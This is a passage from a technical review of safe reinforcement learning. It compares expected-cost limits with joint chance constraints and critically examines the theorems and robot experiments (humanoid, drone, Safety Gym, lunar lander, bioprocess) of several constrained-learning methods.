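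Mestres and colleagues nevertheless use γ below 1 because it works better in their experiments. They describe the resulting excess as at most of order δT(1 − γ), which is accurate for a fixed T as γ approaches 1. But their full bound also has γᵀ in the denominator, which makes it very large for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, it would give no guarantee for their humanoid and drone episodes, which last 500 and 1,000 control steps. They call the guarantee loose compared with the safety they achieve in practice.

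A smoothed version of the cost replaces the constant value for safe states with one that rises as the system approaches the boundary of the safe set. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the same bound holds, and it gives the learner a signal before the system leaves the safe set.

### Limits far above one visit

A limit on expected visits to unsafe states gives a useful guarantee for the joint chance constraint only when the limit is below 1. A policy with E[N] = 1 can make exactly one such visit on every run.

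Benchmark experiments often use much larger limits. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. Shen and colleagues trained policies on one of its navigation tasks with cost limits from 40 to 180 and reported results for limits from 60 to 180. Their algorithm uses the cost limit in place of the allowed probability δ. Because δ is at most 1, their theorem on conservative approximation doesn't apply to any of these limits.

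Markov's inequality still bounds the share of runs with very many visits. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the following table gives the possible range of P(N ≥ 1) for a policy whose expected cost equals the limit, and the largest possible share of runs with many visits.

| Limit on E[N] | Range of P(N ≥ 1) | Runs with 100 or more visits | Runs with 500 or more visits |
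|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005% to 5% | at most 0.05% | at most 0.01% |
| 25 | 2.5% to 100% | at most 25% | at most 5% |
| 60 | 6% to 100% | at most 60% | at most 12% |
| 180 | 18% to 100% | no bound | at most 36% |

The lower end of each range follows from m ≤ T, because violations are least likely when every unsafe run is unsafe at every step. A policy whose expected cost equals a limit of 60 therefore has at least a 6% chance of a violation, so it can't satisfy a joint chance constraint at δ = 5%. At a limit of 25, the strongest guarantee available with 95% probability is that a run has fewer than 500 unsafe steps. Above a limit of 50, Markov's inequality can't guarantee with that probability that a run stays within any budget smaller than the whole episode.

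Limits on expected cumulative cost make sense when each unsafe step does a little damage and the goal is to limit the total over many runs. They also let researchers compare algorithms at the same average cost. But knowing that an algorithm meets such a limit gives almost no information about how often a run goes wrong.

The phrase "safe with high probability" can hide the difference between meeting a cost limit on average and meeting it on most runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected accumulated cost to d and, unusually, states explicitly that this doesn't guarantee a cost of at most d on every trajectory. Its safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner executes satisfies the limit on average. That probability is over the randomness in learning and in the sampling of models. Most runs of such a policy could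 still exceed d, as in the pond example with a budget of 3.

In the experiments, the average is an estimate from a finite number of evaluation runs, which can easily miss rare but very bad ones.

### Measured collisions

Shen and colleagues also measured how the probability of a collision changes with the expected cost. They recorded whether the agent collided at each step of their test runs, then calculated how often a stretch of 3, 10 or 30 consecutive steps contained a collision. They report a roughly linear relation. They also found that collisions were more probable in longer stretches, and regard this as confirmation of Theorem 5.

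The second finding would hold without the theorem, because a 30-step stretch contains ten 3-step stretches and is at least as likely to include a collision as any of them. The linear relation is more informative. If the line passes through the origin, the identity E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × m, applied to stretches instead of whole episodes, implies that m stays the same as the cost limit rises. Looser limits would then produce more stretches with collisions, but not longer or more frequent collisions within those stretches. One could then measure m once and use it to predict collision probabilities at other cost limits, at least for the same task and algorithm.

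The evidence for this is thin, since each estimate comes from only 25 trajectories. Shen and colleagues attribute the instability of their curves to the small sample. The relation also can't extend to whole episodes at these cost limits, because a probability can't keep rising in proportion once it nears 100%. Over short stretches, the probability is further below that ceiling. If a policy makes 60 visits in 1,000 steps, a 3-step stretch has 0.18 visits on average and a 10-step stretch has 0.6, so at most 18% of 3-step stretches and 60% of 10-step stretches contain a collision. But these are averages over the run, and the sliding-window constraint has to hold from every safe state.

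Shen and colleagues conclude from the linear relation that their method also performs better under a joint chance constraint. The method tosses a biased coin to choose between the actions of two trained policies, and at some cost limits it earns more reward than a single policy with the same expected cost. The conclusion would follow if the agent tossed the coin once per run, because the mixture's expected cost and collision probability would both be weighted averages of the two policies' values. But their implementation tosses the coin at every step, which can change how long the agent stays near an obstacle and therefore change m, so equal expected cost no longer ensures equal collision probability.

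## How do learning algorithms use the expected-cost limit, and how safe are the results?

A policy with a true average of at most δ unsafe visits per episode satisfies the joint chance constraint. But a learner without a model can only estimate this average from sampled episodes. It changes the policy slightly after each estimate and repeats this thousands of times, so it can easily finish with a policy that exceeds the limit. The older methods penalize unsafe steps and raise the penalty until the estimated average falls to the limit. A method from 2026 instead restricts every update and comes with a bound on violations throughout training, although its robot experiments don't satisfy the conditions of that bound.

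### One round of training

Suppose the robot crosses the yard in ten steps and δ = 5%, so the limit is 0.05 visits per run. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. One round of training with a Lagrange multiplier λ goes like this:

1. The robot, usually a simulated one, makes 100 runs with the current policy. The learner records the states, actions and rewards, and charges a cost of 1 for every step in the water.
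2. The learner estimates the cost. If the 100 runs contain 12 wet steps, the estimate is 0.12 visits per run. It also trains two more networks, called critics, which predict how much reward and how much cost will follow from a given state.
3. The learner scores each action by the reward that followed it minus λ times the number of wet steps that followed it. With λ = 20, a shortcut that gains 3 points of reward and ends in two wet steps scores 3 − 40 = −37. If the score is below what the critics predicted, the learner adjusts θ to make that action less likely in that state. If it is above, the action becomes more likely.
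4. The learner adds η · (0.12 − 0.05) to λ, where η is a step size. With η = 10, λ rises from 20 to 20.7. If the estimated cost had been below 0.05, λ would have fallen, though never below zero.

The policy gradient theorem lets the third step work without a model. The gradient of the expected score is the average, over sampled runs, of each action's score times the gradient of log π(a | s). The transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ. Because the cost is a sum over steps, each action's score needs to include only the costs that come after it, so a wet step 4 doesn't count against the action at step 7.

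Many implementations use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 algorithm, for the third step. PPO reuses each batch of data for several small updates and discourages large changes in the action probabilities. PPO with an adjustable multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian.

### Making the average strict enough

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2023) connected this kind of training to the joint chance constraint. It starts from a constraint on the average probability of being safe across the T steps of an episode. Requiring this average to be at least 1 − δ is a relaxation of the joint constraint, so it isn't enough to guarantee it. With T = 10 and δ = 5%, it allows an average of 0.5 visits to unsafe states per episode.

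They therefore add a slack ε and require the average probability of being safe over the T steps to be at least 1 − δ + ε. Their first theorem sets ε = δ(T − 1)/T, which makes the requirement 1 − δ/T, or 99.5% in the example. An average risk of 0.5% over ten steps gives 0.05 expected unsafe visits, so the requirement is equivalent to E[N] ≤ δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any violation is then at most δ. The theorem also guarantees that a policy meeting the constraint exists if some policy's probability of any violation is at most δ/T.

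The second theorem covers discounted tasks with no fixed end. If the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states is at most δγ^T₀ for a chosen time T₀, the policy stays safe up to T₀ with probability at least 1 − δ. Mestres and colleagues use the same threshold in their discount correction.

Paternain and colleagues tested the method on a point-like agent that moves through a 10 × 10 square to a goal while avoiding five obstacles. Each obstacle has its own constraint, with a required safety of 99.9%, and its own multiplier. The discount factor is 0.95 and the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. Each of the 40,000 training iterations uses one simulated run to update both the policy and the multipliers. (The listing of this algorithm has a sign error that would raise a multiplier when its constraint is satisfied. Their equation for the update has the correct sign.)

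The final multipliers show how much each obstacle restricts the agent. A round obstacle in the middle of the map, which is easy to avoid, ended with a multiplier of 1.128. A rectangular one near the goal, which forces a long detour, ended with 2.835. Removing the rectangular obstacle and retraining improved the reward more than removing any other obstacle. A designer who sets fixed penalties has to guess them without this information. When Paternain and colleagues used 1.128 as a fixed penalty for all five obstacles, the agent fell short of the required safety. With 2.835 for all five, it was safe but earned less reward than with adjustable multipliers.

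They report that the trained policy was safer than required, but the experiment is weak evidence for the theorems. They don't state which slack they used. Without slack, the constraint for each obstacle allows 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 discounted visits, but guaranteeing 99.9% safety for 100 steps would require a limit of about 0.000006. They also evaluated the policy only 500 times at each checkpoint. If each evaluation was a single run, even 500 runs without a collision would show only that the risk is below 0.6%, six times the allowed 0.1%.

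### Limits that hold only at convergence

Lagrangian training typically starts with a low multiplier, so the early policies take whatever risks increase reward. In the navigation test, average safety reached the required level only after about 10,000 iterations. This is harmless in simulation, but a physical robot would have made about 10,000 runs before reaching that level.

A simple inequality limits the excess over the whole of training. Each round raises λ by at least η times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. (It can rise by more, because λ can't go below zero.) Summing over K rounds gives

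average excess cost ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / (ηK).

If λ rises from 0 to 50 over 10,000 rounds with η = 1, the average excess is at most 0.005 visits, provided the cost estimates are exact. But this average covers all the policies tried during training, and the operator will use only one of them.

The last policy can be bad even when λ has converged, because the search can keep switching between two policies that score equally at the right λ, as in the memory example with δ = 28%. For example, with a limit of 0.05 visits per run, the search might switch between the earlier slow route (0.04) and fast route (0.10). If training stops in a round with the fast route, the operator is left with a policy that averages twice the allowed visits per run.

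Paternain and colleagues prove that the expected-cost problem has no duality gap if the policy class is unrestricted, rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with a margin, so the highest Lagrangian score at the right λ equals the highest reward within the limit. The gap is small for neural networks that can approximate any policy closely. The result justifies searching over λ, but it doesn't prevent the ties. Their convergence theorem likewise bounds the Lagrangian score that the search reaches, not the cost of its last policy. It also assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm comes close to the best possible score for every λ, which nobody can check for a large network.

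### Noisy and biased estimates

Even when a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit of 0.05 visits per run, the estimated cost varies widely between batches. If 5% of runs contain a single visit, the estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.022, almost half the limit. If 0.5% of runs contain ten visits each, 61% of batches contain no visits, and the learner lowers λ after each of them. The remaining batches give estimates of at least 0.10, twice the limit.

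Larger batches reduce this noise but not bias, the error that remains however much data the learner averages. Estimates are biased when the critic underestimates the danger of a state or when the learner cuts off episodes before their consequences appear.

Theorem 8 of Shen and colleagues, which asked for about 600 million samples at γ = 0.995, bounds the effect of noise alone. If the learner tightens its limit by a margin, the number N of sampled transitions it needs for one update at 95% confidence is

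N = ln 20 / (2 · margin² · (1 − γ)²).

For a margin of 0.01 visits and γ = 0.99, this is 3.0 / (2 · 0.0001 · 0.0001), or about 150 million transitions for a single update. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues trained for 500 rounds of 40,000 steps, or 20 million steps in total.

The figure of 150 million is so large because of the factor 1 − γ. The learner measures how often a single step leads into the unsafe set, then divides by 1 − γ = 0.01 to get the discounted number of visits. To keep the error below 0.01 visits, it must measure the frequency to within 0.0001. The theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the noisiest possible data, where half of all steps are unsafe. Real violations are rare, so their frequency varies much less. For a true limit of 0.05 visits tightened to 0.04, a Chernoff bound, which accounts for this rarity, needs only about 300,000 independent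 transitions. Most of the 150 million therefore comes from the proof technique, although the real requirement is above 300,000 because steps from the same run aren't independent.

However, the proof does not establish the full theorem. It bounds the probability that one unsafe policy, fixed in advance, passes the test. But the learner searches for the policy with the highest reward among all those that pass, and unsafe policies that passed by luck often have high rewards. If the learner chose among a million candidates, the same argument would need 840 million transitions instead of 150 million. A neural network has infinitely many settings, so the proof would need a further argument about how similar they are. The theorem also assumes that the cost of the current policy is known exactly.

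### Updates that overshoot

An update can push a policy over the limit even when the estimates for the current policy are perfect, because the data cover the states that the old policy visits and the new policy may visit others. If the new policy takes a different action in only 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one different action. In those runs, the robot may reach states about which the learner has little data.

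Achiam and co-authors introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017 to limit this problem. In each round, CPO maximises the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. The predictions assume that the robot will visit the same states as before, which is nearly true if the policy changes little. CPO quantifies this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and caps it at a value D.

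Shen and colleagues restate CPO's bound on the overshoot. After an update, the discounted cost exceeds the predicted limit by at most

√(2D) · γ · r / (1 − γ)²,

where r is the new policy's highest one-step risk in any state. A common setting is D = 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, which is possible if the robot can stand right at the edge of the pond, the bound is 1,400 visits. The discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is useless here. To bring it down to 0.01 visits, D would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and training would hardly move. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no guarantee of either optimality or safety for CPO, which is a fair description of what the bound is worth in practice. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian remain standard baselines, and newer methods still have to beat them.

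### Restricting every update

In 2025, Mestres and two co-authors applied an optimisation method called robust safe gradient flow to reinforcement learning. The first versions required unbiased estimates, which PPO doesn't provide. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended the method to biased estimates and to constraints on whole trajectories, including the joint chance constraint itself.

Let V₀(θ) be minus the expected reward, and let V₁(θ) be the expected cost minus its limit, so that the policy meets the limit when V₁ ≤ 0. At each round the method looks for a direction u that solves

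minimise ½‖u + ∇V₀‖² subject to αV₁ + ∇V₁ · u + (β/2)‖u‖² ≤ 0,

and then changes the parameters from θ to θ + hu. Without the constraint, the solution would be u = −∇V₀, the direction that improves the reward fastest. The constraint forces u to be the closest permitted direction to that one. The numbers α and β are positive constants and h is the step size.

For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter, α = β = 1, and the cost gradient ∇V₁ is 0.1. Suppose also that following the reward alone would give u = 0.5, which increases the cost.

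| V₁ (cost minus limit) | Permitted range of u | Chosen u |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.32 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.20 to 0 | 0 |
| 0.004 | −0.145 to −0.055 | −0.055 |
| 0.02 | none | −0.10 |

If a policy's expected cost is below the limit, an update may raise it, but only part of the way to the limit. If the cost is at the limit, the update must not raise it, and if the cost is slightly above, the update must lower it. If the cost is so far above the limit that no direction satisfies the constraint, the method ignores the reward and uses −∇V₁/β, which reduces the cost.

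The term (β/2)‖u‖² guards against overshoot. If the gradient of V₁ changes at a rate of at most L, then

V₁(θ + hu) ≤ V₁(θ) + h∇V₁ · u + (Lh²/2)‖u‖².

The constraint says that ∇V₁ · u is at most −αV₁ − (β/2)‖u‖². Substituting this gives

V₁(θ + hu) ≤ (1 − αh)V₁(θ) − (h/2)(β − Lh)‖u‖².

If h is smaller than both 1/α and β/L, the last term can't increase the cost, so V₁(θ + hu) ≤ (1 − αh)V₁(θ). A policy that meets the limit still meets it after the update, and if a policy exceeds the limit, the update reduces the excess to at most 1 − αh times its previous value. With exact gradients, every policy during training therefore stays within the limit if the first one does, which PPO-Lagrangian and CPO don't guarantee.

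### What the bound says with estimated gradients

In practice, the learner has to estimate V₁ and both gradients. Mestres and colleagues allow the estimate of V₁ to have a bias of up to b, and each component of the estimated cost gradient a bias of up to b′. Let n be the number of policy parameters and e a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than

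c = b + e + (√n · b′ + e)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

If the first policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks by the factor 1 − αh per update until it reaches this level. The probability that the bound fails over K updates is at most K times the failure probability of a single update. A designer who knew c could tighten the limit by that amount and have every policy in training meet the original limit with high probability. The method also provably keeps returning to policies that nearly satisfy the standard conditions for a local optimum, again up to an error that depends on the biases.

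More data reduces e but leaves b and b′ unchanged, so the biases limit how small c can be. The gradient bias matters most because the bound multiplies it by √n and divides its square by α. The policy network for the humanoid's squatting task has more than 160,000 parameters, so √n is above 400. Mestres and colleagues use α = 0.00002 and β = 1 for this task, so a bias of 0.0001 in each component would add at least 41 visits to c. With the drone's α of 0.1 and slightly smaller network, the same bias would add at least about 0.007.

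The small α also makes the decay very slow. With h = 0.5, an unsafe squatting policy is guaranteed to reduce its excess cost by only 0.001% per update, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates in training. By contrast, the drone settings halve the excess every 46 updates. If the estimates were exact, a safe squatting policy could use up no more than about 6% of its unused cost allowance during training. The humanoid version therefore works more like a ban on raising the estimated cost than a requirement to stay within the limit.

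### Why the robots trained on a smoothed cost

The theory covers the exact 0-or-1 constraint, which limits the share of episodes with any violation. Mestres and colleagues tried it and found that it "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is sparse. An untrained humanoid may commit a violation in every episode, and identical outcomes give no information about which actions to change. Methods that work directly with the gradient of the probability also face this problem.

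They therefore trained on the smoothed cumulative cost, in which a safe step costs

(δ/T) · (e^(−g) − 1),

where g is zero at the edge of the safe set and grows with distance from it. Far from danger, a safe step earns a credit of almost δ/T, and near the edge it earns almost nothing. If the credit averages 70% of its maximum, the policy may make only about 0.7δ visits per episode, so the smoothing makes the constraint stricter. For the drone, g depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle predicted over the next half second.

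The learner first computes an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if it satisfies the constraint on u. Otherwise, the learner uses the nearest update that satisfies the constraint, halving it up to four times if it would change the policy too much.

The cost estimates come from short stretches of simulation. For squatting, 4,096 simulated robots run in parallel for 24 steps, or just under half a second, per update. The drone's stretches last a quarter of a second. The learner doesn't count costs after a stretch ends, so its estimate of an action's cost can leave out a fall one second later. This truncation biases the estimates, although the half-second prediction in the drone's cost partly corrects for it.

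### The humanoid and the drone

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for three tasks in simulation, with 10-second episodes, 50 decisions per second and δ = 10%:

- In walking, the base of the robot must stay at least 0.67 m high, its sideways tilt within 20° and its forward tilt within 29°, and its centre of pressure inside the area between its foot contacts.
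- In squatting, where the robot imitates a recorded human motion, the base must stay at least 0.4 m high.
- In crawling, also an imitation task, the base and head must stay below 0.2 m. Training starts with a limit of 0.3 m and gradually lowers it.

For each task, they measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which directly estimates P(N ≥ 1), and repeated training with five random seeds. They plot these violation rates over training and describe them in words, but give no numerical values.

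| Task | Compared with | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | PPO without a constraint | substantially fewer | comparable by the end |
| Crawling | PPO without a constraint | keeps the height limit, PPO doesn't | no ranking given |
| Squatting | CPO | fewer | higher |
| Squatting | PPO-Lagrangian | fewer | very similar |
| Squatting | PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty | similar | similar |
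| Drone flight | PPO with fixed penalties | fewer | comparable, slightly favouring PPO |

The comparisons with unconstrained PPO mainly show that the constraint has an effect. The squatting results are more informative because the other methods there also accounted for safety. The new method didn't reach a better trade-off than PPO can with a fixed penalty. Its advantage is that nobody has to find the right penalty, which Mestres and colleagues found depends heavily on the task.

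The Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved at random while others headed for the drone. The unsafe set includes every position within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the edge of the arena, so most violations are near misses rather than collisions. δ was 5%, and the drone made 100 decisions per second. The PPO baseline received penalties for entering this margin, for being about to enter it within half a second, and for crashing. It still sacrificed safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The new method kept the violation rate low throughout training, according to Mestres and colleagues, and its settings needed little tuning.

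Both robots then ran the policies without further training on the hardware. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These were demonstrations, with no count of flights or failures. Confirming a 5% limit on the real drone would take 59 flights in a row without a violation. The limit in training applied only to the simulator, which randomised quantities such as friction, drag and delays because real motors and sensors behave differently.

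The squatting policy needed about 590 million steps, equivalent to 137 days of continuous squatting, so training on the hardware would have been infeasible. Because the unsafe policies existed only in simulation, the main practical benefit of staying safe during training is that a developer can stop at any point and use the latest policy.

### Assumptions the experiments don't meet

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use too few runs per update for their theory, and step sizes that don't satisfy its conditions. For example, suppose that no component of a single run's gradient estimate exceeds 1, the sampling error e must be at most 0.1, and the bound must hold with 95% probability over all 6,000 updates for squatting. The theorem then requires over 800 million runs per update, whereas the experiments used 4,096 short stretches.

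They also have no tight values for the biases b and b′. The critics, the repeated PPO steps on the same data and a common shortcut in handling discounting all introduce bias. Gradually lowering the height limit in the crawling task changes the constraint, so the theorem covers only stretches of training with a fixed limit.

None of this means the policies are unsafe, but the evidence for their safety is the violation rate measured in simulation. Checking that a trained policy meets P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 5% still requires freezing it and testing it on fresh episodes, which takes little time in a simulator that already runs thousands of robots in parallel.

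## Can a learner constrain the probability itself, or use a tighter bound?

A learner can constrain the probability of a violation directly, because policy gradient methods work for any outcome of a run, including whether it stayed safe throughout. The gradient estimates are noisy, so researchers have also tried model-based estimates, safety margins and constraints over short windows. When the constraint allows some visits to unsafe states, conditional value-at-risk can give a tighter bound than Markov's inequality. A method from September 2026 bounds the violation probability of every candidate policy at once, though so far only in small finite models.

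### The gradient of a probability

Let p_θ(τ) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces the run τ, and let S(τ) be 1 if the run contains no unsafe visit and 0 otherwise. P(N = 0) is then the sum of p_θ(τ) · S(τ) over all runs. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p_θ with p_θ · ∇log p_θ, which gives

∇P(N = 0) = Σ p_θ(τ) · S(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ S · Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where the last sum is over the steps of the run. As in the ordinary policy gradient, the transition probabilities drop out, so the learner needs no model. For each safe run, it adds up the terms ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), which statisticians call scores.

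Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derived this formula in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and believe it is the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. If the state includes a violation flag, the formula also follows from the ordinary policy gradient theorem, with a reward of 1 at the end of every safe run. Their policies see only the current state, so in the memory example these policies couldn't learn to wade only after a gust. Giving the policy the flag as an input would fix that without changing the formula.

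The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut at each of ten steps, and each shortcut has a 1% chance of putting a wheel in the water. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of taking the shortcut, and currently takes it half the time. It is safe on 95.1% of runs, and the gradient of that probability is −0.024. The estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of 1.54, about 65 times the gradient's magnitude. Reducing the standard error to half that magnitude would require averaging about 16,700 runs.

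Subtracting 1 from S removes much of this noise without changing the expected gradient, because scores average to zero. Safe runs then contribute nothing, and unsafe runs contribute the negative of their scores. In the example, this reduces the standard deviation to 0.35 and the number of runs needed to about 850. If the shortcuts were ten times less risky, the original estimate would need 1.6 million runs and the modified one about 8,000.

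Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise with a critic. They replace S at step t with

F_t · Q(s_t, a_t),

where F_t is 1 if the run has been safe so far and Q is the probability of staying safe from the next step onwards. A run that fails at step 8 now contributes to the estimate through its earlier steps, whereas the original formula discards it.

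They prove that this substitution lowers the variance of the weights on the scores, but the proof leaves out the scores themselves. They call the claim about the full gradient "merely an intuition". In the shortcut example, even an exact critic lowers the variance by only 3%, because Q is close to 1 whichever action the robot takes. Subtracting the average of Q over the available actions would remove nearly all the remaining noise. With a critic, however, any error in Q can bias the gradient.

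### Relaxation or conservative approximation?

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain describe the usual limit on expected cost as a more lenient form of the joint chance constraint, but they also show that every policy satisfying their version of the limit satisfies the joint constraint. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different thresholds. Paternain and colleagues showed that requiring an average share of safe steps of at least 1 − δ (E[N] ≤ Tδ) relaxes the joint constraint, while requiring at least 1 − δ/T (E[N] ≤ δ) gives a conservative approximation of it.

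A limit on expected visits that lies between δ and Tδ is neither sufficient nor necessary for the joint constraint. With T = 10 and δ = 5%, for example, a limit of 0.2 expected visits allows a policy that makes one visit on 20% of runs, which violates the joint constraint. It also rejects a policy that makes ten visits on 5% of runs, even though that policy satisfies the constraint.

The word "relaxation" causes some of the confusion. Paternain and colleagues write that their "relaxations do not come at the cost of safety", which would be a contradiction if a relaxation always admitted more policies. They seem to use the word for any replacement that is easier to solve.

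Solving the expected-cost problem at both thresholds bounds the lost reward, as shown earlier, but one solution is enough. Let R̂ be the highest expected reward under E[N] ≤ δ, λ the Lagrange multiplier for that limit in reward per visit, and R* the highest reward under the joint chance constraint. Chen and colleagues prove a result equivalent to

R̂ ≤ R* ≤ R̂ + λδ(T − 1).

Raising the limit from δ to Tδ allows δ(T − 1) more visits, and each additional visit is worth at most λ because the most valuable risks come first.

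The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with two passes by the pond, the penalty for a visit is 51 seconds, so the bound limits the saving from the joint constraint to 51 × 0.05 = 2.55 seconds. If the errors on the two passes are independent, the true saving is about 0.01 seconds, because the robot almost never gets wet twice.

### Results with the probability gradient

Chen and colleagues combine the gradient with an adjustable multiplier and prove that the policies meet the safety requirement on average over long training. The proof assumes that the learner nearly solves the policy problem before each change to the multiplier, but in the experiments it takes only one gradient step.

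In a navigation task with five obstacles and δ = 5%, training with either version of the gradient settled near 95% safety after 250,000 episodes. The version with the critic got there faster and with less variation, but its multiplier settled at about 10, compared with about 20 without the critic. The multipliers should agree because both versions solve the same problem. The difference may come from bias in the critic, which estimates the probability of staying safe from just the distance to the nearest obstacle.

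They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent, again with a required safety of 95%. The lander was safe on 84.3% of runs without a constraint, 89.0% with an expected-cost limit, 93.3% with the probability gradient and 95.3% with the critic added. A policy that met the conservative expected-cost limit would have been at least 95% safe, so the 89.0% means that the learner either missed that limit or was given a looser one. Either way, the comparison provides little evidence of how much is lost by using Boole's inequality.

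On a Safety Gym navigation task, the version with the critic reached 94.3% safety, compared with 89.4% under the expected-cost limit. Its return was also higher (6.76 versus 5.63), but both returns had standard deviations of about 6.

### Constraints on short windows

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, seek a compromise between limiting the expected number of unsafe visits and limiting the probability that a run contains any. They require the expected number of windows of w consecutive states that contain an unsafe visit to be at most δ. With w = 1 this is E[N] ≤ δ, and with w = T it is the joint chance constraint. By Boole's inequality, applied to windows instead of steps, every w in between also guarantees the joint constraint.

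They argue that longer windows bring the constraint closer to the joint one, but this is true only for long violations. Suppose a robot is in the water only at step 5 of 10. With w = 4, that step falls in four windows, so when δ = 5% the constraint allows the violation on only 1.25% of runs. Both w = 1 and w = 10 would allow it on 5%. If the robot is in the water for all ten steps, the violation affects seven windows with w = 4, compared with ten with w = 1.

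In practice, their algorithm gives the agent a bonus of λ at every step where the last w states were all safe, and adjusts λ according to whether the whole run was safe. It doesn't use the window threshold, so λ is tuned to meet the joint constraint, and the windows only determine how the bonus is spread over the run. They tested this on six tasks with 200-step episodes and a required safety of 95%. Each cell shows the share of safe runs, then the return.

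| Task | One-state windows | Six-state windows | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 60%, 374 | 87%, 380 | 61%, 3 |
| Ball, circle | 63%, 103 | 84%, 143 | 81%, 18 |
| Ball, reach | 66%, 0.93 | 80%, 1.48 | 76%, −0.66 |
| Car, run | 56%, 241 | 88%, 230 | 87%, 71 |
| Car, circle | 75%, 55 | 82%, 64 | 96%, 27 |
| Car, reach | 89%, 1.18 | 88%, 1.69 | 97%, 0.01 |

Six-state windows gave the best trade-off on most tasks but never reached 95% safety. Only the whole-run bonus produced policies that did, and their returns were much lower. One bonus for a whole run is a sparse signal, which probably explains the low returns in that column.

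### Estimating the probability with a model

Peng and colleagues use a model of the environment to estimate the joint probability of staying safe. In each round, their learner simulates 8,192 runs of 80 steps and counts the share that stay safe throughout. At 90% safety, the standard error of this estimate is only 0.3 percentage points. If the share is below the requirement, the learner adds a penalty that grows with the shortfall. Otherwise, the penalty is zero and the learner optimizes for reward alone.

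They have no convenient gradient for the joint probability, so they update the policy using the gradient of expected visits. They smooth the 0-or-1 cost so that they can differentiate it through the model. Following this gradient usually makes the policy safer, but it can also make it less safe. In the earlier example, the slow route has one wet step on 4% of runs, and the fast route has ten wet steps on 1%. Moving from the fast route to the slow one lowers the expected visits from 0.10 to 0.04 but raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 4%.

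In the car-following task with a 90% requirement, their policy was safe on 90.28% of runs and earned a reward of 50.17. The model-free learner from the earlier comparison, which limited expected visits, earned 31.84. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Boole's inequality being conservative. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy trained with a fixed penalty earned 43.07 with 100.00% measured safety. That policy makes almost no unsafe visits, so it also satisfies the limit on expected visits. At least 11 of the 18 points are therefore lost because the model-free learner didn't find the best policy within its limit.

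A second test required 99.9% safety. The model-free learner reached only 99.43%, so it didn't satisfy its own limit, and the model-based method reached 99.88%. All these figures depend on an accurate model, which is easy to obtain for a car-following simulation with three state variables.

### Safety margins

Another approach tightens the boundary of the safe set until the simulated violation rate is low enough. Chemical engineers call the amount of tightening a backoff. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues apply backoffs to Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. For each constraint, they train a separate network to predict the worst violation that will follow an action. The controller then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted violation, plus the backoff,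 is at most zero.

Their test is a simulated 240-hour batch in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural pigment. The controller sets the light and nitrate inflow every 20 hours. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L, and the pigment must not exceed 11 mg per gram of biomass. A root-finding algorithm adjusts the margins using the 99th percentile of violations in simulated batches.

| Controller | Batches with a violation | Final pigment concentration |
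|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without margins | 82% | 0.169 |
| Q-learning with margins | 1% | 0.166 |
| Model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |

The margins reduced production by less than 2%. The model predictive controller did badly because it satisfied the constraints only in expectation, so noise often made it violate them.

Pan and colleagues say their method guarantees a joint chance constraint, but in this test they tuned the margins for the two limits separately. Two separate risks of 1% can add up to a joint risk of 2%. They also estimated the 1% risk from 400 simulated batches, so the true rate could be a little over 2%. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) likewise replaces the probabilistic constraint with surrogate constraints, then trains a recurrent neural network by policy gradient.

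### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level δ is the average of N over the worst fraction δ of runs. It gives a family of bounds on the probability of exceeding a visit budget. Pick any number t below d + 1. The quantity max(N − t, 0) / (d + 1 − t) is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever N ≥ d + 1. Its average is therefore at least P(N ≥ d + 1), and choosing the best t gives

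P(N ≥ d + 1) ≤ min over t < d + 1 of E[max(N − t, 0)] / (d + 1 − t).

If the CVaR at level δ is below d + 1, this bound is below δ, so the policy satisfies the budgeted chance constraint.

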